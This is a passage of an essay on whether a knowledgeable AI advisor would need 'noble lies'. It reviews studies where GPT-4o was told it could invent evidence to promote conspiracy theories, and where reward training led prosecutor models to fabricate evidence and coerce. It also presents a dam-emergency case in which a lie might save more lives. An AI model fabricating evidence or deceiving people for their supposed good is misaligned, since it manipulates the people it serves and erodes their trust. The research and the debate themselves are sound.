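*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the one the necessity condition calls for. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75 took part, which left out committed believers. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so when the AI argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for a true conclusion.

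The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the researchers told the model it could invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, they replaced this permission with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the AI's supporting claims that an automated fact-check rated false.

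| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing against the theory | False claims | Belief change when arguing for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent evidence | 12.1 points down | 11.8% | 13.6 points up | 26.5% |
| Ordinary, free to invent evidence | 12.9 points down | 4.5% | 11.9 points up | 22.8% |
| Ordinary, with truth constraint | 11.0 points down | 4.0% | 4.6 points up | 5.9% |

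When allowed to lie, the AI spread conspiracy theories about as effectively as it dispelled them. Requiring it to be truthful reduced its success at spreading them by about two-thirds, partly because in roughly one conversation in seven it didn't argue for the theory at all. In these conversations, it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points.

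When the model did try, it still had some success by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The truth constraint is therefore weaker than a requirement to persuade honestly, which would rule out misleading people with true statements. A model can also debunk a false theory one-sidedly, so some of the persuasion behind the 11.0 points may have been accurate but not fully honest.

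The important comparison for noble lies is on the left of the table, where the conclusion was true. The AI lowered belief by 11.0 points under the truth constraint and by 12.1 and 12.9 points when it was free to lie, so the constraint left it with 85 to 91 per cent of its effect. Costello and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these figures.

That doesn't show there was no difference. If the second and third studies are treated as independent samples, their margins of error allow anything from a loss of about five points under the truth constraint to a gain of about one. The studies also recruited participants separately, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. The researchers did not preregister a separate plan for the third study, and they call its results exploratory.

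A bigger problem is that the AI mostly told the truth for the true side even when it was free to lie. The ordinary model's share of false claims was 4.5 per cent with permission to invent evidence and 4.0 per cent without it, so similar results would be unsurprising. The version without safeguards lied more, but comparing it with the third study changes the model as well as the instruction. The researchers found that withdrawing permission to lie made the AI only slightly less persuasive. Giving up the most effective lies available could reduce its persuasiveness more, but they did not test this.

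I suspect the AI made little use of its freedom to lie because true claims were usually persuasive enough. Its training may also have made it reluctant to lie, but that can't be the whole explanation, because under the same permission the ordinary model's share of false claims was about five times as large when it argued for conspiracy theories.

 After all, people have been publishing rebuttals of the best-known theories for decades.

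In the fourth study, which used four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and usually argued against them instead. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, yet people who talked to it when it had been told to promote a theory came away believing the theory 14.0 points less. An almost entirely accurate persuader could evidently have a substantial effect.

The other evidence comes from a later conversation, in which a second AI corrected false claims from the first. Participants who had moved towards a conspiracy theory moved back, but those who had moved away from one stayed away. If the second group's new opinion had depended on false claims, the corrections should have weakened it. But the second AI may have added good arguments of its own against the theory, so this evidence is only suggestive.

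The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most nine points with any model. The posts were mock ones, but the results suggest that a lie can change what people privately believe without much changing what they would say in public, which would matter to an advisor who wanted public action.

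### Why the most persuasive systems were less accurate

The most persuasive systems in the 2025 study were among the least accurate, yet instructing an AI to be accurate did little to reduce its persuasiveness when it argued against conspiracy theories. The results probably differ because persuaders vary in how many accurate claims they have available. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

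Suppose a conversation has room for 22 claims, and each claim, true or false, shifts the audience's view by 0.3 points. A speaker who knows only 15 relevant truths gives up about two points by stopping there instead of inventing seven more claims. A speaker who knows 40 can fill the whole conversation with truths and gives up nothing by being honest. A system under pressure to persuade as much as possible will fill the conversation in either case, so its accuracy will fall whenever it runs out of truths.

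In this simple model, an advisor who knows more loses less persuasiveness by being honest when the conclusion is true. Greater knowledge helps much less when the conclusion is false, because nobody can learn good evidence for something that never happened. This would explain why requiring truthful arguments weakened the case for conspiracy theories so much more than the case against them.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small AI models prosecute historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, before an AI juror. The prosecutor was limited to a fixed list of evidence. When they rewarded it only for increasing the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, its fabrications against a stubborn juror rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the smaller of their two main models, the average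 increase in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then added a penalty for fabrication, coercion and similar tactics. This cut their use by more than half, but training now improved persuasion by only about 27 per cent. The gain was smaller partly because the prosecutor had to seek a conviction however weak the case was. An advisor who chooses its conclusions to fit the evidence would be in a better position. Lack of skill also seems to explain part of the shortfall, since the larger model's persuasion improved by 48.5 per cent under the same penalty when it first learned from clean examples written by a stronger AI.

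Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that details they had invented were not in the evidence, even when the researchers asked them outside the role of prosecutor. A low accuracy score can therefore reflect confusion as well as dishonesty. An advisor who knew the subject well would make fewer such mistakes, and so could be more accurate while telling just as many deliberate lies.

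The weakest part of the simple model is its assumption that all claims are equally persuasive. The figure of 0.3 points is an average for the claims that AI systems happened to make. A noble liar usually tells one memorable story, such as that the gods put gold in some people's souls, or that a sheep has drowned in the well. A story like that might persuade as much as dozens of ordinary claims, and none of these experiments compared one with the best honest alternative. A knowledgeable advisor should be good at finding memorable true stories, but it isn't known whether the best true story is usually as persuasive as the best false one.

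### From paid volunteers to the public

The participants were paid volunteers. The median political conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and the median in the conspiracy studies was between five and ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. If accurate persuasion works by supplying a lot of information, it may lose more of its effect than a short, striking lie does when people stop reading after two sentences.

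Participants also discussed familiar topics, either British policy questions or theories about the moon landings and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. AI models have learned from a great deal of human writing on these subjects, including many good arguments. An advisor explaining a danger that only it had discovered would have no existing explanations to draw on. Even with excellent evidence, it might have to work out for itself how to make that evidence understandable.

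This experiment would be difficult to run with an advisor who knows far more than its audience. The researchers checked claims with AI models that search the web, which works for the date of an Apollo mission but not for a fact that no human has recorded. They could tell the advisor to use only accurate claims, but they couldn't independently check whether it did.

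## Explanations longer than the listener's time and attention

The participants in these experiments were paid to sit and read, but an advisor to a whole population can't count on that kind of attention. Whether an honest explanation works then depends on how long it has to be and how much of it listeners will stay for. The more steps there are between what they already believe and the conclusion, the longer the explanation must be. A defender of noble lies can therefore argue that the truth would have taken too long to explain, without claiming that the audience couldn't have understood it.

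### The steps a listener lacks

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about inferential distance in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, illustrates the idea with the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of evolution could follow the case easily, because she already knows what counts as evidence and why simple explanations deserve some preference. Someone without a scientific background would need to learn those ideas first, and a short conversation would probably end before reaching the evidence for evolution.

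Yudkowsky argues that speakers and listeners both expect the distance to be much shorter than it is, and he gives an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, so everyone shared nearly all background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is worth drinking. In such a band, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks people still react this way. They also overestimate how clear they are, and imagine other minds as slightly altered copies of their own. So a biologist who needs to go back several steps goes back only one and says that evolution is "the simplest explanation". The biologist is then baffled when the listener, who has never had reason to care about simplicity, isn't persuaded.

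The evolutionary part is speculative, and even small bands presumably had skilled trackers and healers who knew things the others didn't. But the error is well documented. For instance, people who tapped out songs overestimated how many their listeners would recognise, expecting it to be half. A knowledgeable advisor could correct its own share of the error by asking questions, but it has less control over the listener's share. Someone who expects a one-step answer may find a ten-step answer evasive, however clear each step is, and Yudkowsky warns that hinting at the distance only makes the speaker sound condescending. This might be less of a problem for an advisor whose superior knowledge everybody accepts, just as few chess players take offence when a program calculates further ahead than they can.

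An explainer who is likely to get each step across can still lose most listeners if the argument is long. As a simple model, suppose an argument has k steps, the listener grasps each one independently with probability p, and missing any step means losing the argument. The listener then grasps the whole argument with probability pᵏ. For 40 steps, that is 13 per cent when p is 0.95, 67 per cent when p is 0.99 and 96 per cent when p is 0.999.

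Shortening the argument helps about as much as clarifying it. With p still at 0.95, a 10-step argument succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Following Aristotle's advice to start from what everybody already accepts, and to leave out what listeners can supply themselves, reduces k.

The model is too pessimistic in two ways. Real listeners differ, and someone who misses the third step is more likely to miss the ninth, so the failures fall on fewer people than the formula implies. The model also leaves out second attempts. If the advisor notices each missed step and explains it once more, again with a 95 per cent chance of success, each step fails once in 400 times and the listener grasps the whole argument 90 per cent of the time. On average, the advisor has to repeat only two of the 40 steps. Most of the failures in the simple model therefore occur because nobody notices where the listener got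 lost, and a conversation can fix that in little extra time.

### How much a better teacher gets from an hour

Greater knowledge would help a lot if it made each step clearer, shortened the argument or caught the steps the listener missed. Research on AI tutors gives some idea of how far it does. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of teaching by one of 13 AI tutors with an hour by an expert human. The 2,383 students worked on questions like those in the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring did about equally well, with an estimated advantage of 0.58 points over AI tutoring that could easily be chance.

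The AI tutors differed greatly in price, but less in results. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost under seven cents per session, matched the human tutors to within the study's margin, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gains as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Students seem to learn a modest amount in an hour from any competent teacher. But the researchers gave the AI tutors only two basic prompts, and a carefully designed tutor might do better. It is also harder to improve someone's general skill at mathematics and reading in an hour than to correct a single belief about a well.

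A smaller British trial had more encouraging results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi had an AI model draft messages for mathematics tutoring, which human tutors checked and could revise. These pupils then solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils whose tutors worked without the AI. The trial had only 165 pupils, and the better result came from human tutors and the AI working together.

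AI models seem to show the curse of knowledge too. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well more than 20 models could predict how hard students had found exam questions in medicine, reading and mathematics. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, and the advanced models tended to overestimate the students. Telling models to imagine a weak student had inconsistent effects, but averaging GPT-5's predictions for several imagined levels of ability raised its score to 0.47.

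Those models are now old, and a related test suggests that at least part of the problem can be fixed. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes models playing characters who lack information that the models have, for example because someone spoke in a language the character doesn't know. Eleven open-weight models used this information in most of their replies, even though most of them could correctly identify what the character perceived. Most of the six proprietary models tested on the same task withheld it. But leaving out a known fact is easier than predicting which step of an explanation will confuse a stranger.

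### Fourteen minutes, a hundred times

A better explainer can raise p and shorten the chain, but the listener's time is still limited. The median conversation in the 2026 study of AI and elite debaters lasted 14 minutes. One conversation of that length on each of 100 public questions would take a citizen 1,400 minutes, or over 23 hours. An advisor that could talk to 50 million people at once would reach the whole country very quickly, but each person would still spend those 23 hours.

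Faster replies would not help much either. In that study, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded a median of six exchanges per conversation, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. Reading the resulting total of nearly 1,800 words takes more than seven minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Reading alone therefore filled perhaps half of the conversation, and improving the advisor would not make people read faster.

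Twenty-three hours spread over a year is about 27 minutes a week. Many people spend longer than that on the news, so the total is not absurd. Explanations also overlap. Someone who learns in one conversation why a positive medical test can be misleading doesn't need to learn it again for the next. But public questions change every year, and many take more than 14 minutes to explain.

Much shorter messages keep much of a conversation's persuasive effect. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with the same models were 41 per cent more persuasive in one experiment and 52 per cent more in another, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. Treatment conversations averaged nine minutes, whereas 200 words take less than one minute to read. Reading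 a hundred such messages would take about 83 minutes.

The comparison is about persuasion, and understanding may still need the longer conversation. But an advisor who only wants the audience to believe or do something may not need 14 minutes.

### Why people ignore what they could easily learn

Even a one-minute explanation can take more attention than a listener will give. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and Christopher Sims later turned the idea into a formal theory of rational inattention, in which people ignore available information because processing it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory and the evidence for it. In the standard model, people choose what to learn and how precisely, then act on what they have learned. They choose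 the plan with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for processing information, usually λ times the expected reduction in their uncertainty.

Suppose a town has two wells and a household knows that one contains arsenic but has no idea which. Let U be what the household thinks it would gain by choosing the clean well over the poisoned one. In the standard model, it chooses correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/λ)). That is 52 per cent of the time if U is a tenth of λ, 73 per cent if U equals λ, and 95 per cent if U is three times λ.

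A household that already favours one of the wells may not listen at all. The same formula gives the confidence at which it stops listening. If U equals λ, a household that begins more than 73 per cent sure of one well will ignore the advisor, even if it has picked the poisoned one. If U is three times λ, it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure. So an advisor can gain attention honestly by making the information easier to absorb, which lowers λ, or by telling people how much is at stake, which raises U if they had underrated the danger. But telling them about the stakes works only if they listen for at least a moment.

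Limited attention is a particular problem for truths that matter a little to everybody. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that most voters know little about policies even when plenty of public information exists, while voters with a large personal stake in an issue follow it closely. Politicians respond by aiming benefits at particular groups and underfunding public goods that help everyone slightly. People who lie for the common good often face an audience whose members would each gain very little by studying the matter.

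However, people can ignore information without rejecting it. In several of the studies that Maćkowiak and colleagues review, people changed their beliefs when researchers gave them facts that were already public. In one, managers of firms in New Zealand received a short, accurate statement of recent economic figures and the central bank's inflation target, which they had apparently never looked up. Those who then lowered their inflation forecasts went on to cut employment and investment compared with their earlier plans.

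Listeners may also not be fully rational about how much attention they pay. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020) let people pay to make a task that demanded attention easier. People were willing to pay more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged the effort of paying attention. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this error. An audience may therefore pay less attention than it should even by its own standards, which is a reason to make honest information easier to take in.

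### The teacher who leaves things out

A well-meaning advisor can sometimes improve people's decisions by telling them less. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question, θ, is 1 for "true", −1 for "false" or 0 for "uncertain". The student can give any answer a between −1 and 1, and his score is −(a − θ)², which falls as his answer gets further from the correct one. Learning takes effort, which he counts against his score as κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after the lesson. The teacher cares only about his score. She decides what information to offer, and he decides how much of it to absorb.

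If there were only two possible answers, the teacher should disclose everything, because the information could only help the student tell one answer from the other. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) proved in their earlier paper, *Attention Management*, that full disclosure is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single question with two possible answers. With three answers, the student must also choose which distinctions to learn, and he may not choose the ones that would help his score most.

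The table works the model out for an exam on which the three answers are equally common.

| Attention cost κ | The teacher's best policy | Average squared error | Error if she disclosed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Disclose everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Downplay: present some true and false answers as uncertain | Rises from 0 to 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Exaggerate: present every uncertain answer as true, or every one as false | 0.17 | 0.22 |
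| 1.5 to 2 | Exaggerate: present some uncertain answers as true and the others as false | Rises from 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student ignores it all | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When κ = 0.68 and the teacher discloses everything, the student saves effort by learning only whether to rule out "true" or "false" for each question. He never learns which answers are uncertain, so he hedges by answering 2/3 or −2/3 every time. If the teacher instead presents one in eight of the true and false answers as uncertain, the label "uncertain" becomes only 80 per cent reliable. The student's best response to that label is still 0, but taking it in requires a smaller change of belief and therefore less effort. He now finds it worth absorbing the whole lesson, and his average error falls from 0.22 to 0.08.

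This theorem supports an advisor who selects and groups information by a rule the audience knows, but it doesn't justify noble lies. The teacher may seem to be lying when she calls a true answer uncertain, but the student in the model knows her disclosure rule before he decides how much attention to pay. He therefore correctly believes that an answer labelled "uncertain" has a one in five chance of not being uncertain. The teacher could call her three groups of questions A, B and C without changing anything. If she hid the rule and he took the label literally, he would be overconfident about every answer in that group, and the theorem would no longer apply.

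The teacher in the model also gives no weight to the student's effort. If she disclosed everything, he could still choose to learn only what the shorter lesson contains, so her holding something back can never make him better off by his own measure, which counts effort as well as marks. In the example, he scores better because she has induced him to work harder than he would have chosen to. Many students might thank a teacher for that, but it is less obvious that citizens would thank a government for doing the same.

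An advisor can also leave out detail in some cases and give it in others. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes a model he built with Ilya Segal in which the listener must spend effort to take in the message. A sender who shares the listener's goals does best by giving a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and the stakes are high, and full information in the middling cases. This saves the listener's attention for where it makes the most difference. A recommendation alone is not always enough. According to the abstract of *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), an inattentive listener will sometimes ignore it, though he would be just as able to ignore a lie of the same length.

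### Short lies and short truths

Shortage of time cannot by itself make a lie necessary, because a true conclusion without its reasons can be as short as any lie. An advisor who has no time to explain how arsenic gets into groundwater can say "The well is poisoned, don't drink from it," which is no longer than the lie "A sheep has drowned in the well." The usual argument from length leaves out this option and compares a short lie only with a long explanation.

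The lie about the sheep does have an advantage, because it includes a reason. Everybody knows that a dead sheep contaminates water, so the listener can get from that fact to the desired conclusion in one step. The short truth gives no reason, so the listener has to trust the advisor. Unlike an honest advisor, who has to work with the actual cause, a liar can always invent one that the audience already understands.

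When the full explanation is too long, an honest advisor's best option is often to give a different true reason. Explaining fully why the water is dangerous might take 40 steps, but "the laboratory found poison in it" takes one, and so does "two families who drink from it have the same sores on their hands", if that is true. These give people some reason to believe the warning without any chemistry. An advisor who knows more about the town and its water should have more such reasons to choose from. Occasionally, none may be both short and convincing, and then the invented story still has the advantage.

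A short truth can also be expanded for people who want more. The advisor can put one sentence on a sign at the well and a paragraph on the back, and offer an hour's conversation to anybody who asks. Each household can stop when it has heard enough, and those who continue find better support for the same claim. People who look further into the sheep story find out that there was no sheep. The liar then has to invent more details or discourage questions, which uses up some of the time the lie was supposed to save.

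An advisor might also lie about the stakes, announcing that the water kills within a week when it actually takes years. People listen more closely when more seems to depend on it, so this could well get their attention when the truth wouldn't. But some honest methods also work on people who think a subject isn't worth their time. The advisor can shorten the message, deliver it when people are about to draw water, or pay them to listen, as the researchers did. Paying everybody would be expensive, but for a single important question the expense might still be less than the harm done when people learn how slowly arsenic works and stop worrying about it.

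### When there are only seconds

Emergencies leave the least time to explain, and officials have often worried that the truth would cause panic. In *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, Karl (2023) reviews this worry in connection with asteroid warnings. He reports that research on past disasters in social psychology and psychiatry has found the belief that people panic at such news to be largely false. If so, many lies told to prevent panic are unnecessary.

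Telling people too little can be the greater danger. Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' in an Underground Emergency*, compared ways of getting passengers out of an underground station. People were slow to react to an alarm bell alone, and left much sooner when announcements told them what was happening and where to go. "There is a fire on the platform. Leave by the north stairs" takes about five seconds to say. Saying "a technical fault" instead of "a fire" saves no time and removes the reason to hurry.

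Honest persuasion is harder when the danger is invisible and the evidence for it is complicated. Suppose an advisor calculates from hundreds of sensor readings that a dam has a 40 per cent chance of failing within the hour. The weather is dry and the dam looks sound. "The dam may break within the hour, leave now" is true and short, but "the dam has broken" would probably persuade more households to leave. Suppose nine households in ten would obey the lie and seven in ten the truth. The other three would have no time to examine the readings or ask questions. If the dam fails, the lie will have saved people whom the short truth would not have. The advisor might find better true words, such as "if it breaks, the water will reach you in four minutes", but these may not always persuade as many households as the lie.

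This is about as good a case for a lie as shortage of time can provide. But the lie may also do harm that isn't included in the count of evacuated houses. If the estimate is right, there is a six in ten chance that the residents will return to find the dam standing. They will then know that someone lied to them, and fewer of them may leave at the next warning than if this one had been honest, because an intact dam doesn't contradict "the dam may break".

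Many emergencies are foreseeable. People living below a dam could learn in 14 minutes, years before any emergency, that dams can fail in dry weather and that a siren means they should climb the hill. When the siren sounds, they already know why they should climb and only have to do it. An official who had no time to explain in that hour may still have had ten years to do so beforehand. Lack of time is a better excuse when nobody foresaw the danger. An advisor that knows far more than its audience might be the first to discover some of these dangers, but it should also foresee many emergencies that would have surprised anyone else.

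## Listeners who do not want the conclusion to be true

Years of warnings may do little to convince people who don't want to believe them. A family with all its savings in a house below the dam has good reason to hope the engineers are wrong, and may find fault with every report the engineers publish. Defenders of noble lies often have such listeners in mind. They argue that if people believe what they want to be true, a better explanation only gives them more to dispute, so the advisor has to tell them something they want to hear.

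### How a wish gets into reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In the standard account, Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), people who want to be accurate use the methods of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Among men, to whom the warning did not apply, heavy and light consumers found the article about equally convincing.

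But Kunda also thought that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable, so an advisor who removes the available justifications one by one should eventually make progress.

Resistance to an unwelcome conclusion starts with what people choose to read. In experiments published in 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to inform themselves even-handedly about gun control or affirmative action. The students could choose among arguments labelled by source, such as the National Rifle Association, and they mostly chose their own side's. When Taber and Lodge had them read arguments from both sides, the students rated the ones they agreed with as stronger and spent longer on the others, largely thinking up objections. Many ended up with more extreme views, especially those who knew most about politics.

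Group loyalty gives people a further reason to resist. The legal scholar Dan Kahan points out that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. He and his colleagues tested this by showing people figures for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Users did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved compared with 84 per cent of the others, but this is easy to miss because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers noticed it more often. Kahan's team then presented the same figures as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people now did much better when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

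That pattern would discourage an advisor who hopes to help people reason better. But in 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for it in a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

### The same behaviour without the wish

We would expect some of this behaviour even from people who have no preference. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dam is unsafe, and a campaigner thinks the chance is 95 per cent. An engineer they have never heard of then says the dam is unsafe. Both think the engineer is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a hack whose findings are no better than a coin toss.

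If both revise their beliefs correctly, the homeowner's 5 per cent rises to 14 and the campaigner's 95 rises to 98. The homeowner also now thinks there is only a 9 per cent chance that the engineer is an expert, while the campaigner puts it at 66 per cent. Neither wanted a particular conclusion, but an onlooker would think they had judged the same report by whether they liked what it concluded.

Many findings could reflect either what listeners want to be true or what they already have reason to believe. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found that Americans who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change rated ChatGPT's answers on the subject as more credible. They may have welcomed the answers, or they may have had more reason to expect them to be right.

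To separate what people want to believe from what they have reason to believe, a researcher has to vary the first while holding the second fixed. To do this, the economist Michael Thaler asked people to guess a number, such as a crime figure, choosing a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Someone without a preference would learn nothing about the source, because they would think both messages equally likely to be true. But Thaler's participants trusted the message more when it favoured their political party.

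So wishes distort judgement, but they don't account for all disagreement. Some answers that look distorted don't reflect what people believe. In a study by John Bullock and colleagues, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Some participants had probably been giving answers that favoured their side instead of the ones they believed.

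The difference matters to an advisor because more evidence should affect the two kinds of resistance differently. If the homeowner is only being careful, three more independent reports from equally unknown engineers would raise his estimate from 14 per cent to 81. If he is protecting the value of his house, he may find a separate fault in each report. It does not follow in either case that a lie would work better.

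### How far resistance goes

The worst case for honesty would be an audience that believes a falsehood more firmly after hearing the truth. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it did. This "backfire effect" became famous, but it has proved very hard to reproduce. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably had this effect. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire doesn't explain why false political beliefs last so long.

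The political scientist Alexander Coppock reached a similar conclusion in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*. He analysed 23 survey experiments and found that groups with opposing views usually moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they received the same information. Because they remained about as far apart as before, it is easy to make the mistake of thinking the evidence had no effect. The homeowner and the campaigner, for example, both moved towards thinking the dam unsafe but still disagreed strongly.

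Corrections can still leave much of a false belief in place. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false beliefs about science did not succeed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Much depends on how success is defined. Chan and Albarracín explain in their 2026 reply that their main measure compares the effect of a correction with the misinformation that remains after it. A score of zero therefore means that the two were equally large, so people could have moved considerably towards the truth.

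Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists have thought that people believe them to feel safe, special or in control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended.

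In June 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* in *Science* warned that the paper's screening criteria had been applied inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

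*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the original team, repeated the experiment while removing one element at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In that version the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy. If conspiracy believers mainly wanted comfort, it should have lowered belief more than the standard conversation did.

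Evidence also weakened beliefs tied to people's group identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who thought it involved fraud. Their confidence in that belief fell, most of all among the strongest deniers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tried the method on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League, which supported that work, reports a durable reduction in belief and more favourable views of Jews.

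The AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs even when it had hardly any evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the shooting of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Belief fell by about seven points more than in a control conversation, with no reliable difference between the political parties. In the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts. It spent more time asking questions and explaining why it makes sense to wait for more information, which are both honest ways to weaken a conviction. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes another AI system that weakened conspiracy beliefs by prompting people to reflect on their uncertainties.

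### The most invested believers

With average effects of this size, most believers still believe their theory. In the two experiments of *Just the Facts*, 17 and 23 per cent of people who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false after the standard conversation. In the original trial, belief also fell less, by about six points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

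In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed the transcripts of the 2024 trial and found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Some said that the AI was naive and believed whatever official sources told it. Others thought that liberals had programmed it. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," and another told the AI to "take a hike".

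Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs. The transcripts can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't show what these participants would have believed without the conversation. But they show that a modest average effect can include people who refused to consider the AI's evidence.

Some of those replies are more about the speaker than the conclusion. A person who thinks that liberals programmed the AI may be willing to hear the same facts from someone else.

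### Flattery, true and false

A liar can make an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept by inventing a false explanation for it. Suppose the town's leading families are descended from the people who dug the well, and they take the news about arsenic as an insult to their grandparents. The advisor could tell them that the neighbouring town poisoned the well. They would probably believe this readily, since it would make them victims of a rival and free them of any fault. They would stop drinking the water, but they might also attack the neighbouring town.

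An honest advisor could tell listeners that their grandparents dug a good well and had no way of testing it for arsenic. If that is true, saying so removes most of the insult without starting a feud. This kind of tact is often possible because whether something is true is usually a separate question from who is to blame for it.

Flattery may not persuade especially well. Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories and could lie whichever side they took. People preferred the AI that argued for the theory, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, presumably because it agreed with something they already half believed. Yet it did not change their beliefs significantly more than the AI that argued against the theory. In the first experiment, the AI arguing against the theory moved 16 per cent of people by at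 least 40 points, while the AI arguing for it moved 7 per cent that far. But these people had started out unsure, and a committed believer might be more susceptible to flattery.

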